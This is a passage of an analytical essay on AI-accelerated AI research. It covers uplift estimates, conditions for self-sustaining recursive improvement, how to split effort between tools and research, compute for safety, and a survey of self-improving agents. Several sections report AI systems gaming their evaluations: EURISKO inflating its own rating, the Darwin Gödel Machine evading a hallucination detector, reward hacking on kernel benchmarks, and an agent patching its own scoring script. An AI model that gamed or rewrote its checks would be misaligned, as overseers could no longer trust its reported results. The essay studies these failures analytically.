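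If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, any acceleration in AI progress has to come from better algorithms. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. On a natural logarithmic scale, these gains are 1.5 and 1.1, a total of 2.6. Doubling the total to 5.2 without faster compute growth means raising the algorithmic gain from 1.1 to 3.7, about 3.4 times its old rate. If efficiency was already growing tenfold a year, as one recent estimate suggests, the algorithmic gain would have to rise to about 2.7 times its old rate.

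Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. That seems reasonable for METR's main estimate, since the same calculation gives 2.2 to 2.7 if AI alone raised the overall pace 1.7-fold. But if the pace rose only 1.4-fold, as METR found with all developers included, and AI caused 80% of the rise, algorithmic progress would need to be about 1.5 to 1.8 times faster.

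Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of one. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from research spending gives labour a weight of a third, which would raise that requirement to 8 to 27 times. If experiment compute has been growing faster than before, a smaller increase in labour would be enough. If the two inputs were strong complements, no increase in labour alone could have produced the speed-up.

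Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 for this reason but doesn't derive the number from a formula. Jones's equation gives a way to check it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort had been tripling every year while algorithmic progress stayed roughly steady. After six months at double speed, a company has made a year's worth of progress, half a year more than usual. Ideas are then harder to find, so staying at double speed takes twice the usual effort multiplied by 1.73 (the square root of three). That is about 3.5 times the usual effort, and squaring it gives a labour uplift of 12.

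| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed at first | Labour uplift needed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 2-fold | 4 | 12 |
| 3-fold | 9 | 81 |

Cotra's tenfold figure therefore fits the bottom of the 2-to-3 range much better than the top. An 81-fold uplift is far above even what staff report informally, so a threefold speed-up lasting six months would mean something besides labour had helped. The first row, which is closer to the estimate with all developers included, gives an uplift of about four.

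Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to the informal reports of about 12. But this isn't strong confirmation, because the formula can produce anything from four to 81 under assumptions that are hard to rule out, and people have misjudged their own speed-ups before. Cotra's definition of a tenfold uplift is also very demanding. The uplift must equal the effect of every researcher thinking, reading and writing ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

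### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, since a burst of automation can speed up research only temporarily. Anthropic's staff and compute also grew throughout the year that METR studied. For acceleration to sustain itself without such growth, each gain in capability must add enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

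Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three terms:

*r* × ε(*F*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

Here *r* is the returns to research, *F* is research effort, ε(*F*, *C*) is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and ε(*C*, *A*) is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. When capability affects new discoveries through research effort, the total elasticity is 1 − β + λ × ε(*F*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*). Requiring this to exceed one, then subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β, gives the condition above.

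In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated what terms they could. They set *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They defined capability so that one ECI point is roughly a 100% gain on a logarithmic scale. This makes the last term about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product then exceeds one if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

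To test this, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed no uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026. That is a gain of about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, at which research effort would have risen almost twelvefold.

That is close to what staff were reporting informally by November. But the newer internal models had presumably gained more points by then, and their exact scores on this scale are uncertain. The table repeats the calculation for three possible scores, each with a twelvefold uplift. The middle column averages over the whole period, as Cunningham and colleagues did. The last column uses only the rise from fourfold to twelvefold and the points gained beyond the first 16.

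| Points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average gain per point | Recent gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 27% |
| 24 | 10% | 14% |
| 30 | 8% | 8% |

All the averages are below 15%. But the condition depends on how much the latest capability gains add to research effort, so the recent figure is more relevant. That figure passes the threshold if the models are less than about 23 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues expected this kind of increase, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

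These figures are probably too high, because they treat a researcher's uplift as a rise in total research effort. If experiment compute has half the weight, every percentage in the table halves, and even the 27% falls below the threshold. The fourfold figure also came from engineers using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the 16 points may not match the uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold uplift was itself very likely an overestimate.

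But the threshold could be much lower than 15%. With the *r* of 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, each point would need to add only about 8%. The original 9% would then be just enough if all the uplift counted, but not if only half did. Other errors could raise the threshold. If AI companies' recent spending on coding agents has made research effort grow faster than threefold a year, *r* may be lower than past data suggest. If some algorithmic gains need larger training runs to work, the elasticity of 6.5 is too high for a company with fixed compute.

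Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without asking anyone about uplift. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one extra ECI point is worth roughly 15–30% more AI labour. If a company spends its money efficiently, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 1% multiplied by AI labour's share of the research budget. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend between half of its research budget (if a point is worth 30% more labour) and all of it (if a point is worth 15%) on running AI. With an *r* of 1.9, about a quarter to a half would be enough. AI companies know this share, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it.

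A company could measure the effect of better models on research more directly by running a randomised trial, in which similar teams use different generations of its own model and the company compares how much research they complete with the same experiment compute. Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Opus 4.7, so a 15% difference would be hard to distinguish from chance. The effect would be easier to detect with models five points apart, because at the 15% threshold the better one should more than double research effort.

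## How to divide effort between tools and direct research

A team that builds a better tool gives up some research now for faster research later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the tool speeds up the research, how long it takes to build and how much research remains. The two-year project below is an example with invented numbers.

### When to stop building

Suppose a team has *T* months. It spends the first *t* months on tools, which multiply its productivity by *m*(*t*), and the rest on direct research. Its output, in months of research at the original pace, is

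output = (*T* − *t*) × *m*(*t*)

Another month of tool building raises *m* but leaves one month less in which to use it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two effects balance when

*m*′(*t*) / *m*(*t*) = 1 / (*T* − *t*)

The left side is the proportional gain in productivity from another month of tool building. The team should keep building as long as that gain, multiplied by the number of months left, is greater than one. With 20 months left, another month on tools has to raise productivity by more than 5%. With 5 months left, the gain has to be more than 20%.

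If *T* is 24 months and each month of building adds 10 percentage points to the original productivity, the team should build for 7 months. It then works 1.7 times as fast for the remaining 17 months, and its output is 28.9 instead of 24. If each month adds only 4 points, the tool isn't worth starting, because the first month would have to add about 4.2 points to break even.

Tools that also speed up tool building are worth much more time. If they increase productivity by 10% a month, compounded continuously, another month of tool building is worthwhile until only ten months are left. The team builds tools for 14 months, becomes about four times as productive, and ends with an output of 40.6.

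That plan fails badly if the tools help with only half of the research. By Amdahl's law, the fourfold gain then makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast, so the ten remaining months produce about 16 months' worth of research at the original speed, a third less than if the team had never built any tools. The best plan would then be to build for about 2 months, which yields 24.2 months' worth, barely more than the 24 the team would get without tools.

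A team that doesn't know how much of its research the tools will help with can spend two months building them and then check whether whole projects finish sooner. If they do, it can keep building, and if not, it has lost very little.

### How many people use the tool

A tool that isn't worth building for one researcher may be worth building for ten. In the two-year example, suppose one member of a ten-person team spends a month building a tool that makes everyone 4% faster. The team gives up one person-month of work and gains about nine over the remaining 23 months.

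Peter Seibel, who was technical lead of the group that built Twitter's internal tools, put this into a formula in *Let a 1,000 flowers bloom* (2015). If *x* of a company's *N* engineers build tools, total output is

(*N* − *x*) × (1 + 0.02 × *x*^0.7)

The first tool builder makes everyone else 2% more productive, and each further one adds a little less. Total output is highest with no tool builders among 10 engineers, 2 among 100 and 255 among 1,000. The 1,000 engineers then produce as much as 1,465 would without tools.

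Seibel guessed both the 2% and the exponent of 0.7, and the answer is very sensitive to them. With an exponent of 0.5, the best number out of 1,000 falls from 255 to about 65. The formula is useful for showing why large organisations should put a bigger share of their effort into tools, but less useful for setting that share.

If only 100 of a company's 1,000 engineers use a tool, the relevant number of users is 100, which is why Seibel wanted Twitter to settle on fewer programming tools. *Create technical leverage* notes that many useful tools are never adopted, sometimes because they are unreliable or expensive and sometimes because the executives involved don't like each other. It is easier to get AI agents to adopt a tool, and a company may run far more agents than it has staff. But tools for agents can go out of date quickly.

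### Tools that go out of date

If a new model will make a tool unnecessary, the tool's benefits last only until that model arrives, even if the project continues for longer. A tool that takes one person a month to build and makes one researcher 10% faster for six months gains only 0.6 months of work. With two users it gains 1.2 months, so it is just worth building.

An engineer at Anthropic described in March 2026 how quickly better models can make parts of a scaffold unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it approached what it treated as the limit on how much text it could handle. The company's scaffold therefore restarted the agent periodically with written notes on the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineer dropped the restarts. The new scaffold split each project into short stages, which the next model, Opus 4.6,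 no longer needed. A planning step remained useful, while a separate agent that checked the work helped only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) recommends deciding what to remove from a scaffold as models improve.

Benchmarks mostly support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published results on programming tasks. Depending on the scaffold, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range may be narrower partly because it covers fewer scaffolds, and because scores have less room to differ as they approach 100%.

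A good scaffold can still save money. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, and the choice of scaffold made a clear difference to only one model's score. But another model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a larger benefit on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each have solved every task if given the best scaffold for each one. However, the best scaffold was identified only after the results were known, and a second attempt in the same scaffold might also have solved some of the tasks.

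Tools that handle the extra work a better model produces tend to become more valuable as models improve, unlike tools that make up for a model's weaknesses, which tend to lose value. For example, the number of code changes that Anthropic merged each day grew more than tenfold, until the system that stores and combines them became the company's biggest development bottleneck. Anthropic replaced it with its own system in five months.

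### Waiting for better tools

If somebody else is improving the tools, a team can simply wait. In 1999 five researchers at the University of Arizona worked out when this makes sense for long computations. As Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, explain, computers at a given price were then doubling in speed every 18 months. A job that would take *N* months on today's computer, started after a wait of *s* months, finishes after

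*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

A job that would take less than about 26 months (18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2) should start at once. For a longer job of *N* months, the best wait is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months. A 41.2-month job should start after a year, when a new computer can do it in 26 months. It then finishes 3.25 months earlier than if started immediately.

This is the same rule as for tools that compound. The number of months to leave for the work itself is one divided by the monthly growth rate, so it shrinks as tools improve faster. If building tools raises productivity by 10% a month, it is best to stop building with ten months left. For computers that improve by about 3.85% a month, the best time to start a job is when it will take 26 months.

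*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applied the argument to AI and concluded that developers would have little reason to train a model for more than 14 to 15 months, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. Epoch AI later lowered the limit to about nine months, assuming that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold. If algorithmic progress were twice as fast, with efficiency growing ninefold a year, the same calculation would give a limit of less than five months.

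Waiting works best for people who use tools that others are improving. A leading AI company would largely be waiting for its own research. It can still start with the projects that the next model won't help with and leave the others until that model is ready.

A small pilot is often better than waiting or committing fully. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business that can adopt AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. Faster expected progress makes AI more valuable to the business, but it can make full adoption now less attractive, because the business might get stuck with today's version. A pilot keeps the choice open and builds skills that carry over to the next system. Full adoption now can still be best if the business would learn much more from it than from a pilot.

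### When ideas get harder to find

Harder ideas don't necessarily make tools a worse investment. In Jones's equation, if tools act like extra researchers, the level of technology that a team reaches by its deadline depends on

(*T* − *t*) × *m*^λ

The best split doesn't depend on the exponent β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, because a higher β reduces the team's progress however it divides its time.

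If the team has a fixed goal instead of a deadline, tools become more attractive as research ideas get harder to find, because there is more research for the tools to speed up. Suppose each month of building again adds 10 percentage points to research speed, and the goal would take 24 months of research at the original pace. The team finishes soonest by building tools for about 5.5 months. If harder ideas double the work to 48 months, the best time to spend on tools rises to about 12 months. Ideas for better tools can also get harder to find, which is a reason to stop building sooner.

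Duplicated effort matters much more. If λ is 0.5, the tool that was worth 7 months under a two-year deadline is worth only about 1.3 months, and raises the output from 24 to 24.1. A fixed supply of experiment compute has the same effect if it is as important as labour and the elasticity of substitution between the two is one. A company should therefore check whether its researchers are short of time or chips before investing heavily in coding agents.

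*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that contributors repeat less work when they share methods and results. Tools for sharing results can therefore reduce duplication, which raises λ and makes other tools more useful.

### Budget shares and elasticities

Most companies build tools and do research at the same time, so they have to decide how to split the budget. A simple rule in economics is to spend on each input in proportion to its elasticity. Suppose 1% more spending on tools raises research effort by 0.2%, and 1% more spending on direct research raises it by 0.8%. A company with $100 million spends $10 million of it on tools. If it moves another $1 million from direct research to tools, tool spending rises by 10%, which raises research effort by about 2%. Direct spending falls by 1.1%, which lowers research effort by about 0.9%. The company gains by moving money until it spends $20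 million on tools, when the gain from moving another million would about equal the loss.

Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any company that minimises its costs, as long as doubling every input doubles research effort. Outsiders can use the rule in reverse to estimate the elasticities from a company's budget.

The reverse step misleads if the company divides its money badly, because the budget reflects only what its managers believe. Those beliefs can change fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less. Better models probably explain some of the rise, but OpenAI may also have been devoting far too little compute to this before. Budgets can also understate true costs, for example when staff receive much of their pay in shares. A one-year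 comparison also leaves out the value that a tool built this year may still have next year.

Even an accurate elasticity shows only the effect of a small change in spending, not how much the company would lose without the tool. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues that this distinction matters especially for AI agents, which tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at any price. Companies therefore quickly run out of good uses for extra spending on agents, even if the first uses are extremely valuable.

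In Cunningham's model, when a company spends the optimal amount, the ratio of spending to value equals the elasticity of value with respect to spending. If that elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, a company whose optimal spending is $1 million on agents and $10 million on people gets $10 million of value from the agents and $20 million from the people. Agents then account for 9% of the spending but a third of the value.

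### When the model is the tool

So far we have assumed that only tool building makes later research faster. At an AI company, direct research does too, because it produces a better model that helps with the next round. A separate tool is then worth building only if it raises productivity by more than the research it displaces would have.

The table again uses the two-year project and the tool that compounds at 10% a month. This time, each month of direct research also speeds up later research by the percentage in the first column.

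| Speed-up from each month of direct research | Best time on tools | Output with no tools | Output with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 months | 24.0 | 40.6 |
| 5% | 10 months | 46.4 | 55.1 |
| 8% | 4 months | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| 9% | None | 85.2 | 85.2 |

In the last row, a month of tool building still raises productivity slightly more than a month of direct research, but not by enough to make up for the lost research. The best tool project is therefore to improve the model.

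Some evidence on scaffolds fits this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compares results in which replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a much larger gain than any scaffold gave the newer models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning engineering and found that adding hand-designed planners, search procedures or teams of agents to a strong model helped little and often made the results worse. The paper hypothesizes that developers now train models to plan, run and debug code over many steps, so the models have already learned much of what a scaffold used to supply.

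The company still has to decide how to divide its computing power between training a model and running it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies much the same logic as the budget-share rule. In one example, a company uses 200 units of computation for training and 100 for running the model. With 26% more computation for training, it could get the same performance with 37% less for running the model, but the total would rise from 300 units to about 315. Using less for training wouldn't lower the total either, so this split is already efficient.

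AI agents that do research face a similar choice when they can modify themselves. *PrimeScientist* (2026) suggests studying how such agents should divide resources between proposing changes to themselves and testing them. Tools such as version control and chip-design software remain separate from the model, so an AI company still has to decide how much effort to put into them.

### A lead over rivals or faster progress for everyone

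A company that mainly wants a lead over its rivals should discount any gains those rivals can copy. Suppose a tool adds 10 points of productivity a month, but rivals immediately get 6 of them. The company's advantage grows by only 4 points a month, which isn't enough to make the tool worth starting in the two-year example. Findings from direct research leak too. Epoch AI lists gossip, researchers changing jobs and rivals working out methods from public information as ways this happens. Even the news that something is possible can lead others to try it. The choice therefore depends on which kind of gain stays private longer. A company can hide an internal tool, as UberTool planned to, but if it sells the tool, its rivals' engineers can use it too.

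Leaks are a benefit to someone who wants the whole field to progress. Companies tend to spend too little on research that mostly helps others. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) estimates that research and development by patenting US firms returns 6.24 times as much to society as to the firm. It cites an earlier estimate of a 57.7% return to society and a 13.6% return to the firm, a ratio of about four. These figures cover all kinds of research and don't show whether the gap is larger for tools. They also leave out any catastrophic risk from faster AI progress.

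Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, study how a society should divide research between fields that build on one another. They find that the more patient a society is, the more it should put into fields whose discoveries help many other fields, such as semiconductors, rather than fields that benefit consumers directly. A society counts as patient if its discount rate is low relative to the speed at which new knowledge spreads.

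Their formula also applies to dividing effort between tools and direct research. In a hypothetical example where only direct research has value in itself and each field draws equally on past work in both, a planner who doesn't discount the future would put half the effort into tools. That share falls to a quarter if the discount rate equals the speed at which knowledge spreads, and to a tenth if the rate is four times that speed.

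Liu and Ma used more than 36 million patents to measure how fields build on one another. They estimate that a better division of research among fields would benefit the United States as much as a permanent 8% rise in consumption. Countries that learn more from abroad have less reason to fund the most widely useful fields themselves. By the same reasoning, an AI company that can easily buy or copy tools should spend less on building them, though AI research would progress more slowly if every company did so. Patents leave out much of what AI companies know, because the companies keep it secret.

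### Keeping safety research in step with capability

Faster tools don't necessarily help safety research keep up. If a coding agent doubles the speed of both safety and capability research, new models arrive twice as often, and safety teams get as much research done between models as before. But this leaves half as much time between models for anything the tools can't speed up, such as watching how people use a model or passing a law. Anyone who wants safety to keep pace should therefore favour tools that help safety research more than capability research, or move effort directly into safety.

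*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the second option. A lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and would take 18 months to get from an automated programmer to AI that outperforms the best human experts. In the main scenario, this ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with a larger share early on, lowers that to 51%, but customers receive 11.5% less service over the period. These probabilities come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements of real risk.

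In this model, early safety research is more valuable because its results reduce every later danger. But better models might make safety research more productive, which is a reason to wait, as faster computers were for Gottbrath and colleagues. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that waiting is better only if both stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have faded. In its main example, a pause that starts as soon as AI can automate programming lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start lowers it further.

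Taking computing power from capability research slows it less than one might expect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same model to competing labs, and halving the share of computing power spent on research delays the end point from 18 months to 22.1 months. The delay is small because the model assumes that research speeds up with the square root of its computing power, and because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. Some safety research also advances capability, and Gan finds that this is the main reason not to commit to a fixed safety share before learning how the research works.

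## What investment in tools has returned so far

Several projects have measured the gains from improving a research tool or letting a tool improve itself. Most report how much a score rose. Fewer report what the improvement cost, and very few test whether the improved tool was better at making the next improvement, as a feedback loop requires.

In 1981 the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat built an early self-improving program, EURISKO, whose rules of thumb could create, change and rate other rules. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) recounts that fleets designed by EURISKO won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the tournament's rules. But one of EURISKO's own rules earned a nearly top rating by adding its name to the list of rules behind each discovery.

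Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program with a much stricter standard. It rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will give better results than leaving the code alone. Such proofs are generally impractical (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*), so newer systems run tests instead. But tests cost money, and a program can sometimes raise its score without improving, as EURISKO's rule did.

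### AlphaEvolve and production code

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve, an agent for problems where a computer can score every answer. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the models build on the best versions. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power. It also made one of Gemini's kernels (small programs that do mathematical operations on a chip) 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

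The last two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Saving 0.7% of computing would be worth $70 million a year to a company that spends $10 billion a year on it, which could pay for a great deal of searching. A year later, Google DeepMind said in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that it now regularly uses the agent to help design its AI chips. The agent also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a store of recently used data), a job that had previously taken people months. The announcements give no costs for any of these searches.

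They also leave out most of the human work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers first had to build an environment, do a small run and work out why results on new data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising. They then did a larger run and had to fix the computing bottlenecks it exposed.

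OpenAI reports bigger savings from similar work. Its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that run it for customers. This and the model's other kernel improvements cut serving costs by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on a smaller model that drafts its text, which made token generation over 15% more efficient.

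If the 20% saving also applies to the agents that OpenAI's researchers use, the same money buys 25% more agent work. That feeds back into research more directly than Google's 1% does. But it provides more copies of the same model rather than a smarter one, and each chip limits how fast a kernel can run.

### Autoresearch

Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is a much simpler system. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change only if the model gets better at predicting text. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in roughly two days and found about 20 that worked. Together these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours according to the blog post *recursive self-improvement*.

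The 700 trials add up to about 58 hours on one chip, which would cost less than $200 at an assumed $3 an hour, not counting the cost of running the agent. The agent found improvements that Karpathy had missed when working by hand, but most were adjustments to existing settings, and a few just changed the random seed. The experiments improved the training code but not the agent itself.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

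The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test. It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, one agent reads its own source code and the logs of its failures, then rewrites the code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that work go into the archive even if they score poorly, because their descendants may do better.

*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another programming test. When the researchers prevented the agent that wrote the changes from improving, the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0%, so that agent's improvement accounted for 11 of the 30 points gained.

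This is the most direct evidence so far that a tool can become better at making the next improvement. But it doesn't show acceleration, since the gains could have shrunk from round to round. Rewriting an agent is also a programming task, so skill at the test carries over to self-improvement more easily than it would in most research. Like EURISKO, the Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its evaluation. When the goal was to make up fewer facts, it sometimes evaded the detector instead.

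Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine try to make testing faster or reduce the incentive to game it. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes ELITE, which generates several different rewrites, compares their code and combines the compatible parts without first scoring each one on programming tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, it raised a starting agent from 60.0% to 85.6%. With more testing, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and HGM, another successor, reached 88.3%, but they took about 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE.

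Another successor, RRSI, limits how much each rewrite can change and rejects changes that seem tailored to the test. It scored up to 4.3 points higher than unrestricted rewriting on benchmarks that it hadn't used for self-improvement.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

The AI company Weco applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. In its system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on a set of research tasks. Srikanth and colleagues guarded against misleading scores in two ways. The inner agent was shown only a public score for its solutions, while the system used a hidden score to decide whether to keep each rewrite. Every version also had the same dollar budget for each task, so none could score higher by spending more.

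Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years developing. Two further runs made progress but kept only two and four rewrites.

Choosing the best of 99 noisy scores tends to exaggerate progress, so the researchers also tested the agents on four benchmarks that weren't used for selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the last two rewrites the system kept weren't clear improvements outside the selection tasks.

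Two of the changes are easy to understand. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, whereas the final agent divides its attempts among five broad strategies. The final agent also works from a short summary instead of its full history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Other additions had no effect, such as a new rule for ignoring lucky high scores, which never changed the agent's choice of solution in the held-out runs.

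The agents also did less reward hacking, which means getting a better score without the intended benefit. In a separate test, they wrote kernels that were scored on their speed in isolation, and the researchers checked how much of the speedup carried over to real training. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. But the test had only 38 cases, so the final agent gamed about 12 and the human-built agent about 15, a difference too small to mean much.

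One of the rewrites also patched a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it repaired the fault rather than exploiting it. But an agent that can patch its own scoring code could also weaken it, which is a good reason to prevent it from changing that code.

None of these results shows that the improved agent was better at improving agents, because Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting during the eight days. In what they call an *ignition test*, the researchers let the version from step 47 do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps and compared these with three runs led by the human-built agent. The average final scores were almost the same, at 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion, and they considered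 further runs too expensive.

### What checking costs

In AIDE², testing a rewrite takes far more compute than writing it. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, found the same in other self-improving agents. Using two models, they gave six methods the same sequences of tasks, 105 in software repositories and 89 on the command line. Each method could learn from a task only after being scored on it. The researchers counted the tokens each method used to do the tasks and to improve itself. The table shows each method's average success rate and total tokens across both models and both kinds of task.

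| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens (billions) | Share of self-improvement tokens spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54% | 0.93 | – |
| A short note of lessons | 59% | 0.95 | None |
| ReasoningBank (a memory of strategies) | 54% | 1.00 | None |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the scaffold) | 57% | 2.55 | 75% |
| RRSI | 55% | 2.73 | 94% |
| EvoSkill (searches for reusable skills) | 55% | 3.04 | 78% |

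The form of self-improvement that used the fewest tokens did best. After every four tasks, the model reviewed its failures and revised a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, without testing whether the new note was better. The methods' success often differed by only a few tasks, so another trial could easily rank them differently, but their token use differed too much for that ranking to change as easily. In one sequence, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest its old skills, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves.

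Improvements that take many tokens could still save tokens overall if the agent did more tasks. On the command-line tasks with one of the models, Meta-Harness used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the note did, but it had used 578 million on improving itself. If it stopped improving and the saving continued, it would make up for those tokens after about 1,700 tasks, but the agents in this experiment had only 89. Every method except the note also spent between 24% and 64% of its self-improvement tokens on changes that no later task used.

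### Agents and people on the same problem

An optimising agent also has to compete with people who could do the same work. METR (2026) proposes comparing the two by *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the person on a larger one.

METR estimated the horizons of six models in its NanoGPT experiment, where each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their programs.

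METR also asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT competition to review the changes made by the two best models. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes worked only because the agents had fitted them closely to the target, for example by freezing part of the network just before the model reached the required score.

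The horizons depend heavily on the human cost of $2,500 for each 1% of speed, which METR based mainly on interviews with two leading contributors. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120 if the true cost were $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it were $10,000. The human cost also depends on how much work has already gone into the code. Early in the competition, when contributors could borrow known techniques, each 1% cost only about $200. Autoresearch's 11% would be worth about $2,200 of human work at that early rate and about $27,500 at METR's rate.

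Cunningham and Shetty explain why agents start fast and then stall by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person can reach the whole tree. Suppose a share *h* of the apples is within the robot's reach. If *x* is the spending on people, *y* the spending on agents, and *u* and *v* the rates at which each finds apples, the share left on the tree is

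*h* × e^(−*ux* − *vy*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*ux*)

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. The table shows the share of apples that people and agents would each pick working alone, if agents can reach 30% of the apples and find them at ten times the human rate for the same money.

| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
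|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $3,400, but agents stop being the best use of the next dollar well before that. The cheapest plan is to spend about $1,350 on agents, which picks 22% of the apples, and then switch to people. Spending a second $3,400 on agents would add only about one percentage point.

In this model, each new generation of agents speeds up research only temporarily. Progress jumps when better agents can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, then returns to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty note that agents could still sustain an acceleration without people if each generation improved its successor by more than its predecessor had improved it. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities.

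The model probably understates what agents contribute. It leaves out the help they give people, and it assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy improvements for agents to find. A new design like the Transformer surely creates some, because it comes with dozens of settings to tune.

### What research budgets reveal

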